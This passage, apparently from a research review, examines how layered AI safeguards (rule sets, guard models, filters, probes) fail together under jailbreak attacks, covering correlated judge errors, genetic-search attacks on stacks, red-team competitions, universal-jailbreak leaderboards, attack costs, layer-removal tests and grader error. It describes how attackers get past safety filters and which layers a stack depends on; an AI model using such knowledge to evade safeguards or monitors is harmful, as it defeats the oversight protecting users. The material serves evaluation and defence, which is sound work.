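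Using judges from different companies didn't help much. The mistakes of a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, overlapped with the others' about as much as those of three judges from a single company overlapped with one another. Language models share errors in other settings too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random.

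These results also show that a developer can learn little from a component test about what a safeguard will add to a stack. On the strict count, the rules and the average judge had nearly the same miss rate on their own, at 13.9 and 13.3 per cent. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three had missed and that one more safeguard would catch. In total, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. On the lenient count, which credits referrals to a human, the figures were 31 and 21. An extra package of rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but added nothing to any of the stacks, because it caught no dangerous action that all three judges in a set had missed.

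Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges fail independently, only that the data revealed no correlation. The uncertainty is wide because the 1.3 per cent in the table rests on seven actions. On another research team's collection of risky commands, where every safeguard missed most cases, the failures of the paired rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete overlap. No one adapted the actions to the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving the stack with one fewer effective layer than its owner expects.

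### Three quantities

An adaptive attacker changes the numbers in the formula and also breaks its assumption that both safeguards receive the same input, because the attacker will use a different input for each. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose seven safeguards the previous section described one at a time, therefore separate three quantities that other work on layered safeguards tends to treat as one.

| Quantity | What the tester does | What it shows |
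|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attacks each safeguard separately, with inputs tailored to it | Whether the same harmful requests can get past both |
| Joint failure | Sends both safeguards the same input | Whether one input gets past both |
| Success against the assembled stack | Attacks the whole stack | What a real attacker would achieve |

Suppose an attacker wants an answer to one harmful request. The attacker writes one version in ordinary prose to get past a filter that blocks improbable text, and a second version that disguises the request's purpose to get past a guard model. Both attempts succeed, so the request counts as a shared vulnerability. But the guard model might have caught the first version and the filter might have caught the second, in which case neither version would have passed both safeguards. The full stack would then fail only if the attacker could find a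 single version that gets past both, and the separate attacks don't show whether that is possible.

The formula needs the joint failure rate, but a developer with a report from a separate red team for each safeguard knows only the shared vulnerability. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work confused the two by describing safeguards as failing on the same inputs when the inputs were different by design.

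### What repeat attacks on the bare model reveal

To measure shared vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 harmful requests got past each safeguard when the genetic search was run against it alone. They then correlated the records for each of the 21 possible pairs of safeguards. Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. On their own, those figures look like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

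The researchers then repeated the test on the bare Vicuna model, with no safeguards. They attacked it three times from independent starting points and correlated the records of those runs with one another. The three correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620. This is about as high as the correlation between two real safeguards, which would appear to show shared weaknesses even though no safeguards were present. The runs correlate because some requests are easy to get answered and the search finds them every time.

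Five of the 15 pairs were above the baseline of 0.620, by at most 0.026. The three baseline figures differ by up to 0.094, and the typical margin of error for a pair was much wider than that, so no pair could be distinguished from the baseline. The same was true for a second attacker, the language model that rewrites its own requests, with a baseline of 0.296.

This means that the experiment doesn't show that any particular combination of safeguards causes the overlap. It doesn't mean that the safeguards are independent, which would require correlations near zero. Most of the overlap comes from the requests, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against the bare model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs dropped from 0.585 to 0.171. They had expected to find a common cause, since all seven safeguards surround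 the same model and its trained refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. Their data can be explained without such a cause but don't rule it out.

The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110, but a low correlation can simply mean that one safeguard hardly ever fails. When two failure rates are very different, the correlation can't be high. For a safeguard that fails 3 per cent of the time and one that fails 72 per cent of the time, the maximum is about 0.11, even if every failure of the stronger one is also a failure of the weaker one. The low correlations therefore don't show that the guard model is the ideal partner for any other safeguard.

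On Llama-2, which refuses much more often, the baseline was too unstable to use. The first two runs gave a correlation of 0.504, and every pair of safeguards fell below it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A third run gave baselines of 0.237 and 0.171, which no longer supported that result. A tester who repeats an attack only once could easily publish a figure as unreliable as 0.504.

Two safeguards that block nothing will fail on the same inputs, even if they don't share blind spots. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent all 800 final prompts from their searches on Vicuna to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so both passed on Vicuna's own answers and their results had a correlation of exactly 1. Two more of the seven safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. The researchers recommend including the bare model in such comparisons, because a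 safeguard whose results match the bare model's isn't doing anything.

On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its results matched the bare model's almost exactly (correlation 0.965). The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but its results had a correlation of 0.520 with the bare model's, so it changed the outcome much more often.

### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed next attacked assembled stacks with the genetic search. They compared each stack's attack success rate with the rate a developer could predict from component tests, which is the share of requests on which every component had failed when attacked alone. These are the rates on Vicuna, in per cent.

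| Stack | Predicted from parts | Best member alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Six, without the guard model | 47 | 65 | 57 |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| Both probes | 67 | 73 | 75 |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67 | 73 | 76 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 59 | 65 | 66 |

The attacker succeeded on 57 per cent of requests against the six-safeguard stack, compared with the 47 per cent predicted from the component results. The stack still performed better than its best member, the perturbation aggregator, which failed on 65 per cent alone, but the improvement was 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17. None of the four pairs performed better than its stronger member. For all five stacks, the attacker's measured success rate was above the prediction in each of the three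 runs.

The seven-safeguard stack can't test the prediction, because too few attacks succeeded to show a difference. Its attack success rate is low almost entirely because of the guard model, which handles the genetic search better than any other attacker. On Llama-2, the seven safeguards stopped all 300 attempts. Without the guard model, 6.3 per cent of attempts on Llama-2 succeeded. The predicted rate was 1.3 per cent, and the rate for the priming prompt alone was 5.3 per cent.

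Simply multiplying the six safeguards' separate attack success rates would have been far less accurate than the researchers' method. The product is about 14 per cent, a quarter of the measured figure. Each rate already includes the attempts on which Vicuna itself gave no harmful answer, so multiplying them counts the model's own resistance six times. If the six safeguards did nothing, each would have an attack success rate of 74 per cent, the same as the bare model, but multiplying the rates would give a combined rate of 16 per cent.

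The more careful prediction was still too low, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions that separate tests can't reveal. A safeguard that adds an instruction or garbles the request changes what the next one receives. The attacker also searches against the whole stack at once and isn't limited to the inputs that worked on its parts.

The researchers' own baseline suggests a simpler cause for at least part of the gap. The search involves luck, so two runs don't succeed on exactly the same requests. With a success rate of 74 per cent and a correlation of 0.620, the exact formula gives about 67 per cent as the share of requests on which two runs against the bare model would both succeed. The researchers' method would therefore predict a rate of 67 per cent for a stack of two non-existent safeguards, when the measured rate would be 74 per cent. That difference is about the size of the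 gap for the four real pairs. Interaction is especially unlikely to explain the gap for the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic, since neither blocked any of the genetic search's prompts when tested alone. The prediction for the six-safeguard stack should be even further below the measured rate, because six separate runs have more chances of bad luck than two.

The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of the ten-point gap comes from interactions. Whatever the cause of the gap, a developer who relies on the prediction will tend to think the stack is safer than it is, because the prediction counts only requests on which several separate attacks all happened to succeed, while an attacker needs to succeed only once against the stack.

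### Harmless requests

Correlation has the opposite effect on false refusals. The stack refuses a harmless request if any one safeguard refuses it. For two safeguards that each refuse 10 per cent of harmless requests, the combined rate is the sum of their rates minus the share that both refuse. That is 19 per cent if they are independent, 13.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.6 and 10 per cent if they refuse exactly the same requests. A designer who looks for safeguards that miss different harmful requests will probably also get safeguards that refuse different harmless ones, and users will notice all of those refusals.

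Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the seven-safeguard stack on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests. In separate tests, 60 of these requests had drawn a refusal from at least one safeguard. If the safeguards had refused independently of one another, the total would have been 81. If their refusals had overlapped completely, it would have been 39, the number that the priming prompt refused alone. The safeguards therefore refused many of the same requests, and a developer would have predicted a false refusal rate of 60 per cent for the stack from the separate tests.

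The assembled stack refused 83 per cent of the harmless requests. It refused all 60 that it was expected to refuse and another 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Luck in the search can't explain the 23 extra refusals, because nobody had optimised the harmless requests. These refusals are by far the clearest evidence in the experiment that the safeguards interact.

The researchers trace the extra refusals to the priming prompt, which tells the model to be cautious, and the perturbation aggregator, which sends it garbled copies of the request. The model may answer a harmless request that sounds slightly suspicious when either safeguard is used alone, but refuse a garbled version when it has also been told to be cautious. If it refuses most of the copies, the user gets a refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the probes then read activations that the other two safeguards have already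 altered. The guard model doesn't explain the gap, since the stack without it refused 82 per cent when its parts had suggested 56.

Of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, the full stack answered two.

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model more than tripled these refusals, from 26 to 83 per cent, but made no measurable difference to the genetic search's success. A developer who tested each safeguard singly would have learned that most of the six were nearly useless against this attack, but would have underestimated how many refusals they would cause in combination.

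### Old models and a single ordering

The results for assembled stacks have the same limits as those for components, because both sets of tests used small, old models and single messages. The researchers also tried the safeguards in only one order, with the two checks on wording first, followed by the probes, the guard model, the priming prompt and the aggregator. They point out that the same seven safeguards in another order would be a different system with its own results.

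The jump in false refusals may not carry over to a stack of filters alone. A filter that either blocks a request or passes it on unchanged can't make the next filter more likely to refuse, so if all of them check the original request, the stack refuses exactly the requests that at least one filter would refuse on its own. Safeguards do interact once one of them changes the request, the instructions or the model. For example, the fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 changes the model, so any check on the answer then has to assess a different model's writing.

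Some evidence from a newer model suggests that component results can mislead about attacks too. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) achieved a 71 per cent attack success rate against a layered pipeline that had held existing attacks to 0 per cent on the same requests.

The harder problem is that nobody can measure how correlated the safeguards' failures are in the strongest current stacks. A tester can see whether two safeguards fail together only if both fail reasonably often. On Llama-2, where the guard model let through about 1 per cent of attacks, the correlations between its repeat runs were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704, which are too inconsistent to give a usable estimate. Alotaibi and Ahmed regard finding a method that works for effective safeguards as an open problem.

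Without knowing how correlated the safeguards' failures are, a developer can only use the component results to place the whole stack's miss rate within a wide range. Two safeguards that each miss 1 per cent of attacks will together miss 0.01 per cent if their failures are independent and 1 per cent if they fail on the same inputs. A developer who reports the lower figure is claiming a miss rate a hundred times lower than the component tests can support, and would have to attack the assembled stack to find out which figure is closer.

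## Testing the assembled system from outside

A tester can attack an assembled stack by sending harmful requests through the interface customers use and recording whether a harmful answer comes back, how fast, and at what cost. The tester doesn't need to know how the safeguards' failures correlate, or even which safeguards there are. The value of the results depends on decisions made beforehand: which deployment configuration to attack, what the attacker knows and can spend, which harmful tasks to try, and when to stop.

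### Fixing the terms of the attack

The same model name can cover more than one configuration. In June 2026, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic offered one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 with safeguards for the public and Claude Mythos without them for trusted organisations. Shortly after the public version's release, the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July with the jailbreak addressed. Tests from early June and July may therefore have covered different stacks under the same name. SecureBio saw scores on its refusal test shift even from one day to the next, and took this as evidence that developers keep adjusting the safeguards around their models.

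Settings within a configuration matter too. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the safeguards of several companies in *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that attacks AI systems to expose their weaknesses. They note that a model is generally harder to jailbreak when it reasons longer before answering, because it has more room to notice the attack and a monitor has more text to check.

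The weakest attacker a tester can imitate makes one plain request and gives up if the model refuses. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes such a test, in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The testers used no jailbreaks and did not ask again after a refusal, and the article calls this "close to the easiest examination" a model could face.

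Results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, show how much test results can depend on the attacker. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent it plain harmful requests through DeepSeek's own service, and it refused every one. When they used three attacks that took little skill, they got harmful answers 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every domain they tried. The cloud company Ubicloud gave the same model 93.5 points out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. Ubicloud used published attacks from JailbreakBench, while FAR.AI staff took some time to develop two of the three attacks in *Security Stress Test*. The two groups may also have tested different configurations.

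The choice of test requests can also make a safeguard stack look more effective than it is. If every request states a harmful purpose, a filter can score well by detecting that statement, which a real attacker has no reason to include. Timm and colleagues therefore wrote half of their requests so that the content itself was dangerous, whatever reason a user might give, and had outside experts review them.

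The stopping rule determines what a test can measure. A team that stops at its first success learns how long a break took but not how often attacks work. A team that makes a fixed number of attempts gets a success rate. A team that runs out of time without a break gets only a lower bound on how long a break takes, and readers can interpret that bound only if the team reports how hard it tried.

### People, prizes and programs

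The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks partly because red teamers probe the system, see how it reacts and adjust their next attempts. This can uncover weaknesses that nobody had thought to put in a test set. It also makes the result hard to reproduce, since a second team would try different things. As with adaptive tests of a single filter, the result depends on the attackers' skill and time, so a red team's report needs to state both.

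Outside testers get less time than internal teams, who can keep testing for as long as their employer likes. For one developer, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside groups that tested before release, the longest with between two and three weeks of continuous access. Only four of the nine had jailbreaks or safeguards explicitly in their scope: FAR.AI, the security company Gray Swan, and the American and British government institutes. Others tested for things such as whether the model could automate AI research or would act deceptively. A long list of outside testers is therefore weak evidence that anyone spent long attacking the assembled system.

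Outside testers may also not be free to publish what they find. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it includes summaries of outside assessments in its own documents and supports testers who want to publish more, after it reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy. This review prevents the publication of attacks that work, but it also means the public sees the results only after the developer has checked them.

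A bug bounty pays people who report a working jailbreak. Its results are hard to interpret as a measurement because the developer knows how many valid reports arrived but often not how many people tried and gave up. Five reports could mean that the stack is weak or that many people took part. No reports could mean that the stack is strong, that the reward is too small, or that somebody found a jailbreak and chose not to report it. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by registering participants and logging every attempt, which makes the bounty more like a competition.

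Competitions do record the total number of attempts, so a success rate can be calculated. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, includes a competition that ran for 12 days in November 2026. In it, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, which is 2.8 per cent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

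Those rates need careful interpretation because Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, so someone who breaks a model after ten messages has made ten attempts. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the 157,308 breaks are presumably the same few ideas reused. Larger prizes should also attract more skilled people, so a model's break rate could rise from one competition to the next without any change in its safeguards. In October, Gray Swan and several AI labs announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes, the largest pool so far according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

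Red teams often report the time they needed to break a system instead of a success rate. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, compares models this way but calls it a "pretty rough metric". The attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro show one reason it is rough. They took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, and the quickest was also the most successful, at 100 per cent compared with 99.6 for the other two. It was quick because it reused, unchanged, a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for the previous DeepSeek model. The 15 minutes exclude the work of inventing that jailbreak. The time needed to break a stack can therefore drop sharply when someone posts a jailbreak, even if the stack itself has not changed.

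Automated attackers avoid some of these problems, because a program can make the same attempts against every model. But their findings are limited by the attacks the program can put together.

### 1,500 attacks on four models

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 jailbreak building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined blocks at random for 1,000 of the attacks. One experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500, without tailoring them to any model. The researchers fixed every attack in advance, so no attack adapted to a model's replies.

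The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so they tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75 per cent of all 72. They call an attack that passes the last round a universal jailbreak, since a user could apply it to most harmful requests in that domain.

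| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | – | – |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the first round, the researchers ran the two newer models at a medium level of reasoning and the others at higher levels, which, if anything, should have made the newer models easier to break.

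About 6 per cent of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the ones the red-teamer chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2 and 46 per cent. Both searches used the same building blocks, so the gap comes from the red-teamer knowing which ones to combine. But the two searches found largely the same weak areas in each stack, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the two models and five domains. Random search seems to be a good way to find a stack's weak areas, but not to measure how weak they are.

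When FAR.AI says that two models "broke", it means that each had a universal jailbreak in at least one domain. Its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes the stronger claim that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The full results don't support this, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The random search also found none in biology for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

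The zeros for the two strongest models are also limited as evidence, because the test was least demanding for those models. Timm and colleagues left out attackers that adapt to the target because running them on this scale would cost too much, and they acknowledge that such attackers can be especially effective against the most robust systems. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and published a Minimal Standard alongside it that works in the same way.

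### What a break costs

FAR.AI gets its headline prices by dividing the money it spent on attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That gives the average price of one jailbreak to someone who buys in bulk, whereas an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries one attack at a time and stops at the first that works:

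cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

The estimate also discounts near-duplicates, since ten variations on one idea are harder to stumble upon than ten separate ideas. For Grok 4.5 and cyberattacks, three ways of calculating the cost give very different answers:

- average spending per universal jailbreak: $24
- an attacker who screens each attack on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred: $206
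- an attacker who skips the screening and runs the full check on every attack: $954

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimated cost with screening runs from $307 for chemical weapons to $581 for cyberattacks in the four domains where the random search found a universal jailbreak. The claim that both weak models broke for under $300 holds for the average, but not for an attacker who wants a single jailbreak. Grok 4.5 was still the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, under every setting the researchers tried.

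The first term is the price of an attempt, so a developer that doubled its charges would double the measured cost of breaking its model without making it any safer. A price cut would lower the measured cost, again without changing the model's safety. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which took skilled people time to build. For anyone without those tools, Timm and colleagues present the dollar figures as a relative comparison.

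For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is only a lower bound of about $14,200 per domain. If a universal jailbreak exists, finding it would cost at least that much, with 95 per cent confidence. This assumes an attacker who uses the same search method, and someone with a better idea might spend far less. The bound is also $14,200 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the random search found none. It therefore does not show which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

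Prices and counts also don't reflect how dangerous the answers from a universal jailbreak are. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan's tracker measures something else. For chemical and for biological weapons, it gives the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds, and it covers 54 models. The attacks come from Gray Swan's competitions, and some of them run over several messages. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. These are the scores of three models from November 2026, in per cent:

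| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

Gray Swan measures the share of all attempts that succeed, while FAR.AI counts the attacks that work on at least 75 per cent of requests, so these numbers don't show that OpenAI's stack has become weaker since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it. Suppose a tester tries 1,500 attacks on a model and 3 per cent of all attempts succeed. If each attack works on about 3 requests in 100, none comes near FAR.AI's threshold and the model has no universal jailbreaks. If 45 of the attacks work on every request and the rest never work, it has 45. Gray Swan's measure would be 3 per cent in both cases.

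Which case is worse depends on the attacker. Someone with one question can keep trying, so a low chance of success per attempt may be enough. Someone who needs answers to a hundred connected questions, or who wants to pass a method on to others, benefits much more from an attack that works nearly every time. A developer that publishes only one of the two figures leaves out the risk from one of these types of attacker.

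Gray Swan also sells testing to the companies it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers "findings rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The company has a published independence policy and says it publishes every result in the tracker. But because the test items are private, outsiders can't check the scores by running the test themselves.

### One index, two kinds of object

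Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a third public comparison, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations, according to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026). Four are public, such as OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The company built the fifth itself to test whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreaks. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

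The Safety Index covers harmless requests as well as harmful ones, unlike a count of jailbreaks or a break rate. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. A model that refused everything would lose points on the Safety Index, though it would come first on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, so the test includes any filters the developer runs there. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. Its ranking therefore combines system tests of closed models, which cover the model and any filters together, with component tests of open-weight models, which mostly measure trained refusals.

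The company has a good reason for this choice. It wants to imitate a motivated attacker, and an attacker who has downloaded a model can leave the filters off. But it also wants to help organisations choose a model, and they need to know how safe each model would be in the setup they plan to use. Suppose a closed model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and an open one 85 per cent. A hospital that plans to run the open model behind its own filter can't tell from these figures which option would be safer. Its filter might more than make up the difference, and the closed model's lead might come entirely from a similar filter. Someone who accesses an open-weight model through a company's service, as FAR.AI did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is using yet another configuration.

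Arena, a company that ranks AI models, avoided this mixture in its first safety ranking of agents by testing 15 models, all open-weight. *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the test. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each to every model five times, in an environment cut off from the internet. On average the models carried out the request in about 15 per cent of runs, ranging from 3.6 per cent for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2 per cent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They carried out an average of 28.8 per cent of requests at least once in the five runs. In 29.5 per cent of cases, a model took some action before it refused, so a tester who looked only at the final reply would have missed that action. Arena plans to test closed models by the same method, and will then have to decide how to handle their filters.

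Testers also disagree about how to count a filter's blocks. Scale Labs gives a blocked harmful request a harm score of zero, but it doesn't count a blocked harmless request as a refusal. Under these rules, a service whose filter blocked every request would get a perfect score on both measures. SecureBio's researchers counted a block as a refusal whether the request was harmful or harmless, so in their test the same service would score badly for refusing every harmless request.

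A score can hide a weak stack in other ways. The Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5 from MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety in normal use and its safety under attack. A system that answers harmful requests freely, with or without a jailbreak, has a gap of zero, so the gap is useful only alongside the two scores it comes from.

### What a pass leaves open

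FAR.AI's test shows that none of its 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but it can't show why. The input filter might have stopped nearly all of them, in which case a single new way around that filter could expose everything behind it. Or the model might have refused them even with every filter off. Timm and colleagues write that the most robust safeguards appear to result from more than a year of work on layered defences. That is plausible, but it is an inference from what the developers have published about their safeguards, and the test gives no evidence about any single layer.

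The same difficulty arises when a stack improves. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed similar or went up. An outsider can't tell whether the change in biology came from a new filter, different training or missing knowledge. The cause matters because a new filter on the public service would have no effect for a customer whose configuration leaves it out, whereas a change in the model's training would probably carry over.

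A pass for the complete stack also doesn't show how much protection would remain without one of its layers. A filter can fail because of an outage or a faulty update, and a developer may switch one off for approved customers.

### Removing one layer at a time

The obvious remedy is to remove safeguards and attack again, and the simplest version removes all of them at once. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, and tests the idea on models that are now old. GPT-4o did worst because it had dangerous knowledge and often complied with dangerous requests. o1 also had a great deal of knowledge but refused reliably, so it looked safe behind a controlled service as long as nobody stole or retrained it. Testing only with safeguards, or only without them, would have missed part of this. The comparison shows the combined effect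 of the safeguards, but not which ones are responsible for it.

For that, a tester has to remove the safeguards separately. The experiment on Vicuna in the previous section included one such removal, which showed that the guard model had provided nearly all the protection against the genetic search.

An invented example shows what a fuller set of removals could reveal. Two stacks each have an input filter, trained refusals and an output filter, and an attacker succeeds against each stack 2 per cent of the time.

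| Configuration | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 | 2 |
| Without the input filter | 60 | 3 |
| Without the trained refusals | 3 | 3 |
| Without the output filter | 2 | 3 |
| Without either filter | 62 | 70 |

Tests from outside give the same result for both stacks, but Stack A depends almost entirely on its input filter, while Stack B can lose any one safeguard with little harm. Removing safeguards one at a time could also mislead the owner of Stack B, who might conclude that neither filter does much and drop both to save money. Attacks would then succeed 70 per cent of the time. Only the last row shows that each filter makes up for the loss of the other.

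Finding such pairs requires a much larger test. With *n* safeguards, removing one at a time takes *n* + 1 rounds of attack, including one on the complete stack, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For five safeguards, that means 6 rounds compared with 32. An outside team with three weeks of access could spend three and a half days on each of 6 rounds, but less than a day on each of 32.

Replaying old attacks takes less work than searching for new ones. If an attack failed against the complete stack but succeeds without the output filter, the filter was needed to stop it. Replay gives only a minimum estimate of the filter's contribution, because a real attacker would also look for new attacks suited to the weaker stack.

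Some safeguards are hard to remove. A developer can switch off a filter, but trained refusals are part of the model, so removing them requires a separate version without that training. Removing identity checks changes who can attack but not the filters they face, so a test with a fixed team of attackers can't measure the effect.

Outsiders cannot run any of these tests through a public service. They need the developer to build the reduced configurations and give them access. Anthropic's supply of Claude Mythos to trusted organisations shows that a developer can give outsiders a model without its safeguards, but testers would need the intermediate configurations, with only some safeguards removed, to answer the question. Developers also have a reason to keep the results private, since an attacker could use a table like the one above to decide which safeguard to concentrate on.

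A developer can partly measure what each safeguard adds without removing any of them. During a test, the developer has every safeguard judge every request and records the verdicts, but lets none of them block anything. The developer can then see from the log which attacks only one safeguard would have caught. This works for filters that read the same text, and it requires little beyond running them. It works less well for safeguards that change the request or the model. Because nothing is blocked, attackers also don't learn which attempts would have failed, so they have no reason to adapt as they would against the real system.

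## Grader error, repeated attempts and rare failures

A test that removes a safeguard or compares two stacks measures the difference between two attack success rates. Part of that difference can come from measurement error. The grader may misjudge answers, the model may respond differently when a prompt is repeated, and a short test may miss a rare failure. These errors can affect both component tests and system tests.

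### Errors by the grader

Few testers can pay people to read thousands of answers, so most use a language model as the grader. In the experiment with seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed checked their grader with 6,474 pairs of identical calls, at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. In 4.7 per cent of the pairs, one verdict was "harmful" and the other "harmless". The researchers therefore had the grader judge each answer five times and used the majority verdict.

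The grader also refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 answers, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuses to assess harmful text. A second grader from another developer judged all 240 and found 167 of them harmful. Most of the refusals were on answers to the genetic search's attacks. The table shows the search's success rate on Vicuna, in per cent, under different ways of handling these refusals.

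| Safeguard | Grader's refusals counted as safe answers | Second grader's verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 74 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 66 | 74 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 58 | 65 |
| Guard model | 3 | 3 |

Counting an answer as safe when the grader refuses to judge it makes the weak safeguards look better, but not the strong one, the guard model, which left almost no harmful answers for the grader to refuse. If a developer did this in a new test and compared the result with the correct 74 per cent for the bare model, the token-anomaly statistic would seem to have stopped 8 per cent of attacks, though it blocked none.

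The two graders agreed on 78 to 87 per cent of a sample of other answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.59, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing any verdicts. This annotator agreed with the grader on 79 per cent of a sample of answers where its five verdicts were unanimous, but on only 56 per cent of those where they were split. On the answers the grader had refused to judge, the annotator and the second grader agreed 77 per cent of the time. When answers were repeated, the annotator gave 93 per cent of them the same label as before.

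The annotator called 494 of the 618 answers harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels raises the attack success rates by up to 6 percentage points. An increase of that size can't explain the gap between 3 and 74 per cent, so the guard model's result stands, but it is too large to ignore when two safeguards differ by 5 or 10 points.

The choice of grader can change a test's result substantially. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same instructions and the same 900 answers from a model under attack. The share they classed as compliance with a harmful request ranged from 1.0 to 24.8 per cent. On another 900 answers, Claude Opus 5 classed 179 as compliance and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classed none. Llama-3.1-8B had put most of the successful attacks into a neighbouring category, "evasive". It still agreed with the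 study's reference grader on 78 per cent of the answers, because most were plain refusals that any grader can recognise.

Leaving out the three smallest graders narrows the first range to between 12.2 and 24.8 per cent, but the highest figure is still about twice the lowest. The graders had to reply with a single word, and Bin Safi didn't test models trained specifically for grading, so small graders may do better in other conditions. A tester can easily spot the fault by printing how many answers fell into each category. An overall agreement figure hides it. In *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that would shift power, for example, the grader agreed with the majority of annotators on 54 of 60 answers but missed all six that the majority considered harmful.

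Other graders wrongly flag safe answers as harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437. Four other graders did little better than guessing on a balanced selection of these answers. They would do better on a full test, which would also include the answers that the first grader had passed as safe, including the obvious refusals. Using several graders together didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

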